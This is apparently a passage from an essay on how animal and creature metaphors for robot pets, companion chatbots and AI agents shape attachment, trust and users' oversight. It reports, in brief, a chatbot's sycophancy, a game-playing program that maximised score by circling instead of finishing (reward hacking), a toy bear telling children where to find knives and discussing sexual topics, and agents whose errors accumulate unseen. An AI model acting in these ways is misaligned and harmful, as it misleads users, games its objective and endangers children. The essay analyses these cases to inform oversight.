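The chatbot cases also involve a form of oversight that the laboratory experiments did not cover, in which a company corrects a system by changing the model's behaviour. Users' grief can make that correction harder. Both companies partly reversed their changes. Replika's maker restored erotic role-play for existing users in March 2023, and OpenAI gave paying customers the older model again within days. Some of the pressure came from people who just preferred the old product. Even so, GPT-5 was meant to be less sycophantic,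 and a company that expects its users to mourn may put off similar corrections. Makers of robot pets will face the same problem once they can change a pet's personality through an update. They might reduce it by announcing changes early, or by correcting a fault without altering the habits that owners recognise.

### Whether these bonds count as attachment

According to *Human-AI attachment*, the classic definition of attachment requires more than seeking closeness and feeling distress at loss. The attachment figure should also act as a safe haven, giving comfort in hard times, and as a secure base, giving someone the confidence to explore.

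By that standard, the evidence on machines is incomplete. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The review concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the studies don't show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Involvement instead ranged across a wide spectrum. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when companion AI changes or disappears, likewise finds that the evidence doesn't establish emotional dependency on these systems as a clinical disorder.

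De Freitas, by contrast, told the Harvard Gazette that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself and can give people security and support that make them more resilient. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, also presents attachment research as a way to explain these bonds. *Human-AI attachment* partly supports him, since it cites studies in which Replika and other applications evoked attachment behaviours similar to those between people.

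The two sides disagree less than it seems. The Reddit posts are good evidence of distress at loss, which is one part of the definition, but they give little evidence of whether users turned to the chatbot first when something went wrong or felt bolder because they had it. The nursing-home trial used a questionnaire about pets and measured none of these behaviours. The evidence supports saying that some people grieve for machines, but not yet that they are attached to them the way a child is attached to a parent.

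Researchers could use repairs as a natural experiment. When a robot pet goes back to the factory for two weeks, they could record whether its owner feels distress, looks for comfort elsewhere and calms down when it returns. Some owners could agree in advance to receive an identical robot with the old one's memory. If they accepted it as the same pet, their bond would be with the personality, and a maker could replace faulty hardware without much resistance.

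For oversight, what people do with a machine matters more than how their feelings for it are labelled. Someone who is only fond of a machine may still refuse a replacement, while someone strongly attached to it may send it for repair at the first sign of trouble, as many owners would take a sick dog to the vet.

### Furry robots and talking toys

Newer products aim for stronger bonds than AIBO's. In May 2026, Colin Angle, the former head of iRobot, which makes the Roomba, showed a prototype of a furry robot called a Familiar. He said the next era of robotics was about machines that can "build and sustain human connection". According to Banino, the robot is supposed to learn the routines and moods of the people it lives with, whom Angle's company calls guardians. It might nuzzle someone who seems stressed, or nudge someone who has stared at a phone for too long. The company expects to start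 selling it in 2027 for about what it costs to keep a pet.

Ira Renfrew, the company's co-founder, says a Familiar is not a pet replacement. It has no screen or notifications, and he says its success will depend on whether owners end up more connected to their lives, "not more attached to the machine". These are a manufacturer's hopes for a product that isn't yet on sale, and there is no independent evidence on whether people trust a Familiar or do what it prompts them to do.

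Researchers could use a Familiar's nudges to study whether owners defer to it. A nudge to leave the sofa is wordless advice, and an owner who gets up despite wanting to stay has deferred to the robot. Researchers could compare how often people get up when a Familiar nudges them and when a watch vibrates. They should include some bad nudges, such as when the person is ill and needs rest.

A device that recognises moods and routines has to monitor its owners closely. This monitoring may be closer than they expect, since people in Dennler and colleagues' survey thought animal-like robots could not see or hear much.

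Toys that contain language models make this more pressing, because children talk to them. In January 2026, *Wired* reported that Bondu, which makes a talking plush dinosaur, had left about 50,000 transcripts of the toy's chats with children open to anyone with a Google account. Researchers found the problem, and the company fixed it. The transcripts show that children tell such toys a great deal, but they don't show that children would have told a talking robot or tablet less.

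Parents may also supervise a soft toy less carefully than a phone. In 2025, the US consumer group PIRG tested AI toys, including Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy that used an OpenAI model. In long conversations, Kumma told the testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics. A parent who hears a child chatting to a bear in the next room has little reason to suspect this. There seems to be no published experiment on whether the bear's shape makes parents less watchful. Researchers could test this by giving families the same chatbot in a bear, a humanoid doll or a plain speaker and counting how often parents read the conversation logs.

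The best evidence on disclosure comes from adults using ordinary chatbots. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a study by Yutong Zhang and others in which users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, particularly if they had few people to talk to. The article concludes that confiding in a machine makes people worse off. But unhappy people may confide more because they are unhappy, and those with few friends have fewer alternatives, so the pattern alone can't show that the chatbot did any harm. The study also doesn't cover animal-like machines. People already confide in real dogs, which can't reply or repeat what they hear. An owner who brings that habit to a talking robot dog may forget that its maker can keep a recording.

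### Do robot pets deceive their owners?

Sparrow objects to robot pets because they give lonely people the appearance of a relationship in place of a real one. He accepts that a good enough imitation could produce all the feelings a real dog does, and he thinks this makes the problem worse.

Sparrow starts from why people value pets. A dog can share an experience with its owner because it has experiences of its own, and its affection has value because it is real. A robot has no experiences or affection, so love for it is misdirected. Sparrow then claims that nobody could love a robot as they love a dog unless they believed, at some level, that it loved them back. Owners who love a robot but say they know it's a machine must therefore hold this false belief subconsciously. He argues that people have a duty to themselves, though only a weak one, to see the world accurately, and that they breach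 it by spending time and energy on a worthless relationship. He considers designers more at fault, because they act wrongly if they intend the delusion and perhaps even if they merely foresee it.

To support this, Sparrow imagines connecting elderly relatives to a virtual-reality machine that convinces them they are at dances and on ski slopes, while they lie in a drab nursing-home room. He thinks few people would find this acceptable, even if the relatives knew the truth and wanted to stay connected. He does not object to robot dogs as toys, on a par with a television or a spinning top, and he concedes that his argument would no longer apply if a robot ever had a real personality.

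The main reply is that affection for AIBO doesn't require a hidden false belief. People cry over characters in novels without thinking that the characters exist, and children love teddy bears that they know are stuffed. The forum posts support this reply, because so many members wrote about AIBO's technology and its mind together. Spaz's owner could describe exactly how an interest in a gadget had turned into love. Sparrow would answer that such love proves a subconscious error, but this weakens his theory, because no statement by an owner could then count against it.

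Moyle and colleagues' trial doesn't settle the matter. Only the active seal gave residents significantly more pleasure than usual care did, so some of the comfort may depend on the machine seeming to respond. The residents also had dementia, and some may have taken either seal for a live animal, whereas readers of a novel know it is fiction. In interviews with 20 family members from the trial, relatives did not see the robot as demeaning and enjoyed watching residents talk to it as though it were a pet, Reuters Health reported in *Families of dementia patients see positive effect of social robot seal*. Their views answer the charge of indignity better than the charge of deception, since the residents were the ones at risk of being deceived.

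Peter Kahn, who worked on the AIBO studies, told The Christian Science Monitor that a real animal's needs teach children that their own desires don't always come first (*If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*). A robot dog can stay in a cupboard for a month without suffering. Sparrow notes that some designers already make robot pets sulk, because a pet that demands nothing soon becomes dull. The child then learns to respond to needs the robot doesn't have.

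The objection is most convincing when a false belief would change a decision. An owner who enjoys pretending that a robot dog is pleased to see them can still switch it off before going on holiday, but one who believes it will be frightened in the dark may leave it running, with its camera on, for two weeks. Sony's promise of "real emotions" encouraged that belief, and a maker could avoid doing so by saying plainly that the robot feels nothing when it is off.

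## Creature language about language models and AI agents

A language model generates text by predicting likely words. Unlike a robot dog, it has no body, so people who present one as a creature use words or a logo. Some critics do this to get readers to stop crediting chatbots with understanding, while at least one AI executive does it to make people fear what AI might become. In China, users of one AI agent turned its lobster logo into a joke about keeping a pet.

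### A parrot that doesn't understand

The best-known animal metaphor for language models comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). They define a stochastic (probability-based) parrot as a system that haphazardly stitches together pieces of language from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the coherence when they interpret the result.

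Bender told Tech Brew (2021) that people automatically give meaning to a model's well-formed English and can easily believe that the computer is telling them something. She wanted the metaphor to keep them from being fooled by this and to get developers to think about which patterns in the training data they were reproducing.

Unlike most animal framings, calling a chatbot a parrot should make it seem less able to think without making it seem more able to feel. People who use the metaphor aren't asking for sympathy for the chatbot. The metaphor could therefore help oversight by making users less deferential to the system without making them reluctant to stop it. But it could also make people reject good work. Users can test whether a program runs without knowing whether the model that wrote it understands it.

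### From a parrot to a flock

The parrot metaphor describes systems that produce text, but AI agents also act. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) proposes the term "stochastic flock" for agents, meaning a network whose interactions can produce results that nobody planned. He writes in his newsletter, Cybernetic Forests, that he is stepping back from the parrot metaphor only when he describes such systems.

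*Stochastic flock*, a post on the blog Making Science Public, says the parrot metaphor is used to criticize people who see intelligence in a chatbot, while the newer flock metaphor is used to warn that people may be unable to direct or restrain a group of agents. Salvaggio says that errors in these systems "stack up invisibly" until something reveals them. If an agent takes 20 steps per task and gets each one right 98% of the time, about a third of its tasks will contain at least one error, assuming errors are independent and nothing corrects them. A user who reads only the final message may see no sign of these errors.

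The metaphor could also mislead a supervisor. A flock of birds has no leader, but some agent systems have a central component that assigns the work, as Making Science Public points out. A supervisor who imagines a leaderless flock may not look for that component, although pausing it could be the quickest way to stop the agents. The post also quotes a commenter asking whether the flock metaphor abandons the main point of the parrot metaphor. If a flock can do what no single bird intends, perhaps many mindless parts can together form something more capable.

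### Something grown

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses creature language to argue that people should take AI more seriously. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech at a conference in Berkeley, he recalled seeing creatures in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, the creatures are real even with the light on. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

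Clark calls AI systems creatures mainly because developers grow them more than they build them. They set up the right conditions, and the result is more complex than anything they could have designed. He says his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is sentient, because a system that nobody can fully explain or predict is frightening either way. He wants this fear to lead to more transparency, with the public forcing AI companies to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

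But anyone can understand his best example of the danger as a fault in a machine, without imagining a creature. In 2016, he and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, wrote about a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to finish the race, but it was maximising its score, so the boat went round in circles, hitting the same high-score target and repeatedly setting itself on fire.

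Clark also claims that people who don't believe in the creature are "guaranteed to lose". This ignores that people could treat AI as a dangerous and unpredictable machine. Engineers can be extremely careful around a nuclear reactor without thinking it is alive. Creature language may even work against Clark's purpose, since he also talks about taming AI and living with it, which could make some listeners think of a pet.

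### Ghosts instead of animals

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) argues that today's language models are a different kind of intelligence from animals. He was responding to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Sutton wants AI to learn from experience as animals do, and has said that researchers who understood a squirrel would be almost done.

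Karpathy replies that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has prepared its brain. Developers can't repeat evolution, so they train models to imitate the documents people have put on the internet. He calls the results "ghosts", meaning imperfect copies of what humans have written. He is advising researchers, not users, and he still thinks researchers could borrow ideas such as curiosity and play from animals. He also thinks further training might make the ghosts more animal-like.

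Karpathy's account nevertheless gives reason to doubt that experience with animals will help people supervise a language model, as Lum hoped it would with robots. A dog that has learned not to jump on visitors will probably remember tomorrow. In *AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy told the podcaster Patel that users couldn't just tell a model something and expect it to remember. Developers have been working on this since 2025, partly by having agents keep notes in files. Karpathy also compared what a model learned in training to a hazy memory of something read a year ago. Users therefore get much better answers about a book if they give the model the relevant chapter, which keeping a dog would not teach them to do.

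### Raising a lobster

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It can manage a user's email and control a web browser. Its Chinese nickname was inspired by its logo, a red lobster, according to *'AI lobster' propels launch of localized Chinese products* (Cheng, 2026). People in China call running the agent *yǎng lóngxiā*, or "raising the lobster", according to Sinica Podcast's *Raising the lobster*.

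Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 1,000 people, including students and retirees, queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen one Friday in March to have engineers install OpenClaw. Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) describes one of the new lobster keepers, Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker who was training the agent, hoping it could organise specialised knowledge of the industry.

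The phrase casts the user as the keeper of an animal that improves with care. This could help oversight if users let a new agent read their email but not send any until it has proved reliable. It could do harm if they excuse a leaked password as they would a puppy's accident, because an agent won't outgrow a security flaw. Chinese regulators were already warning about security risks.

Raising a lobster may also feel quite different from raising a puppy, because the Chinese verb covers livestock as well as pets, and a lobster farmer cares mainly about the harvest. The news reports can't show whether the phrase affected anyone's trust. Cloud companies were releasing their own versions and local governments were offering grants to startups, so the agent might have been just as popular without an animal logo.

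### How the public describes AI

Few Americans think of an animal when researchers ask them to describe AI. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 people on Prolific to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and explain their answer. They surveyed about 1,000 people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and the sample closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. They removed answers that resembled ChatGPT's, which left 11,790 metaphors. They then grouped similar answers with software and merged the groups by hand into 20 main metaphors.

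| Metaphor | Share of answers | Association with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | 0.01 |
| Brain | 10% | 0.15* |
| Search engine | 9% | −0.10* |
| Assistant | 8% | 0.00 |
| Robot | 8% | 0.02 |
| Computer | 7% | 0.00 |
| Child | 4% | −0.17* |
| Animal | 2% | Not reported |
| God | 1% | 0.16* |
| Thief | 0.5% | −0.60* |

The last column gives points on a five-point trust scale, and asterisks mark statistically significant results. The analysis controlled for participants' age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI, and for how warm, competent and human-like their metaphors were.

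Only 210 people, about 2%, chose an animal, and their share showed no clear trend. Animal metaphors were more common among people under 38. The percentage is approximate because the grouping of answers was imperfect. For example, one participant called AI a wolf in sheep's clothing, and the researchers' method grouped this answer with characters from folklore. The survey ended more than a year before OpenClaw appeared, so animal metaphors may be more common now. During the survey, people became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant and less likely to compare it to a computer.

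Participants who compared AI to animals disagreed about how far to trust it. One called it a "tame wolf" that could be dangerous, and another compared it to a loving dog that might suddenly bite. A third saw a brilliant pet that wants to please. Someone else suggested training AI like a dog, teaching it one task until it gets it right 100 times out of 100 and then trusting it with others. This is a sensible test of whether to rely on an agent for the first task, but a perfect record at sorting email is little evidence that it can book flights.

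### Metaphors, trust and adoption

Cheng and colleagues measured trust by asking whether AI would be accurate, safe and good for most people. They measured willingness to adopt AI on a seven-point scale, with questions about relying on its information and decisions and about sharing data and feelings with it. "God" and "brain" were associated with greater willingness to adopt AI (by 0.40 and 0.23 points), and "thief" with less (by 0.69 points).

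The tone of a metaphor explained more of the variation in trust than its category did. Metaphor categories explained another 3% beyond background information and AI use, and scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness explained a further 6%. Going from the lowest to the highest warmth score was associated with 1.26 more points of trust, and the same change in competence with 1.23 more.

The regression gives no separate figure for animals, possibly because they served as the baseline for the other metaphors. If so, people who compared AI to an animal trusted it about as much as those who compared it to a tool, after controlling for warmth and the other scores. But an animal metaphor may affect trust mainly through warmth. Cheng and colleagues list animals among the warmer metaphors, which suggests that animal metaphors go with more trust in AI.

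They also list animals among the more human-like metaphors. This may be partly because their method counts a metaphor as human-like if a language model assigns "he" or "she" a higher probability than "it" as a word for AI. People often call a pet "he" or "she", so the score can't cleanly separate animal framings from human ones.

None of these associations shows that a metaphor changes trust. People who already trust AI may choose flattering comparisons, and the researchers say their data can't establish cause. The survey measured what people said they believed and would do, not whether they caught an AI system's mistakes.

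### A companion with or without a mind

For *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum. Each person read a randomly assigned description of Jackie, a companion on the app Replika, then chatted with it for 15 minutes. Half read that Jackie reflects and responds thoughtfully, with a "deep mind and emotion". The other half read that it draws on a database and simulates social functions without any mind or emotion.

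People who read the minded description saw more potential for feeling connected and in step with Jackie (p = .04). The paper reports a difference of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, but its other figures imply about 0.8. Both groups still rated this potential below the middle of the scale. The descriptions had no significant effect on whether people thought Jackie could inspire or improve them (p = .57).

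It isn't clear how well the descriptions worked. The two groups mentioned signs of a mind about equally often when giving their impressions of Jackie after reading the description, though many people said they were unsure. The result needs repeating because each group had only 23 people.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about creature language, because neither description mentioned an animal. The minded version described Jackie as having thoughts and feelings, which is closer to how people see a human than a dog. The mindless version resembles the parrot metaphor, so the result hints that calling a chatbot a parrot could make it less appealing as a companion. The experiment can't show whether users would check the chatbot's answers more carefully, because Banks and Li didn't measure trust, reliance or override.

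Banks and Li suggest that repeatedly reminding users they are talking to a machine may deprive some of them of a meaningful connection. This is a reasonable concern for a companion app, but when an agent has access to someone's bank account, the reminders would be worth a weaker connection if they helped the user notice mistakes.

### Watchful or indulgent?

Creature language could make people more watchful, because a creature may do something unexpected. It could also make them more indulgent, because owners forgive their pets. Clark hopes it will make people watchful, but the lobster joke could easily make them indulgent. No published experiment seems to have tested either prediction with a language model or an AI agent.

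The closest evidence on whether animal language makes people more watchful comes from research on crime. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people read about crime as either a "virus" infecting a city or a "beast" preying on it. Those who read about a virus were more likely to prefer rehabilitation to punishment. Describing something as a dangerous animal may therefore make people want firmer control over it, but the participants gave opinions on policies and didn't supervise anything.

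People may also become more afraid of AI without changing their minds about what should be done. In the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues, describing an AI as autonomous made AI in general seem more threatening but did not change support for regulating it. A frightening metaphor could similarly worry users without getting them to read an agent's activity log.

The two predictions could both be true, because watchfulness affects whether people notice a mistake and indulgence affects whether they correct it. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes while managing a mailbox. Users who think of it as a wolf notice 16 and correct 15, while users who think of it as a pet lobster also notice 16 but correct only 8. If the lobster group had noticed only 8 and corrected them all, they would have made the same number of corrections but needed a different remedy. An alert would help users who miss mistakes,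 but users who notice mistakes and let them go might need a rule that the agent can't send anything until they have fixed the errors they found.
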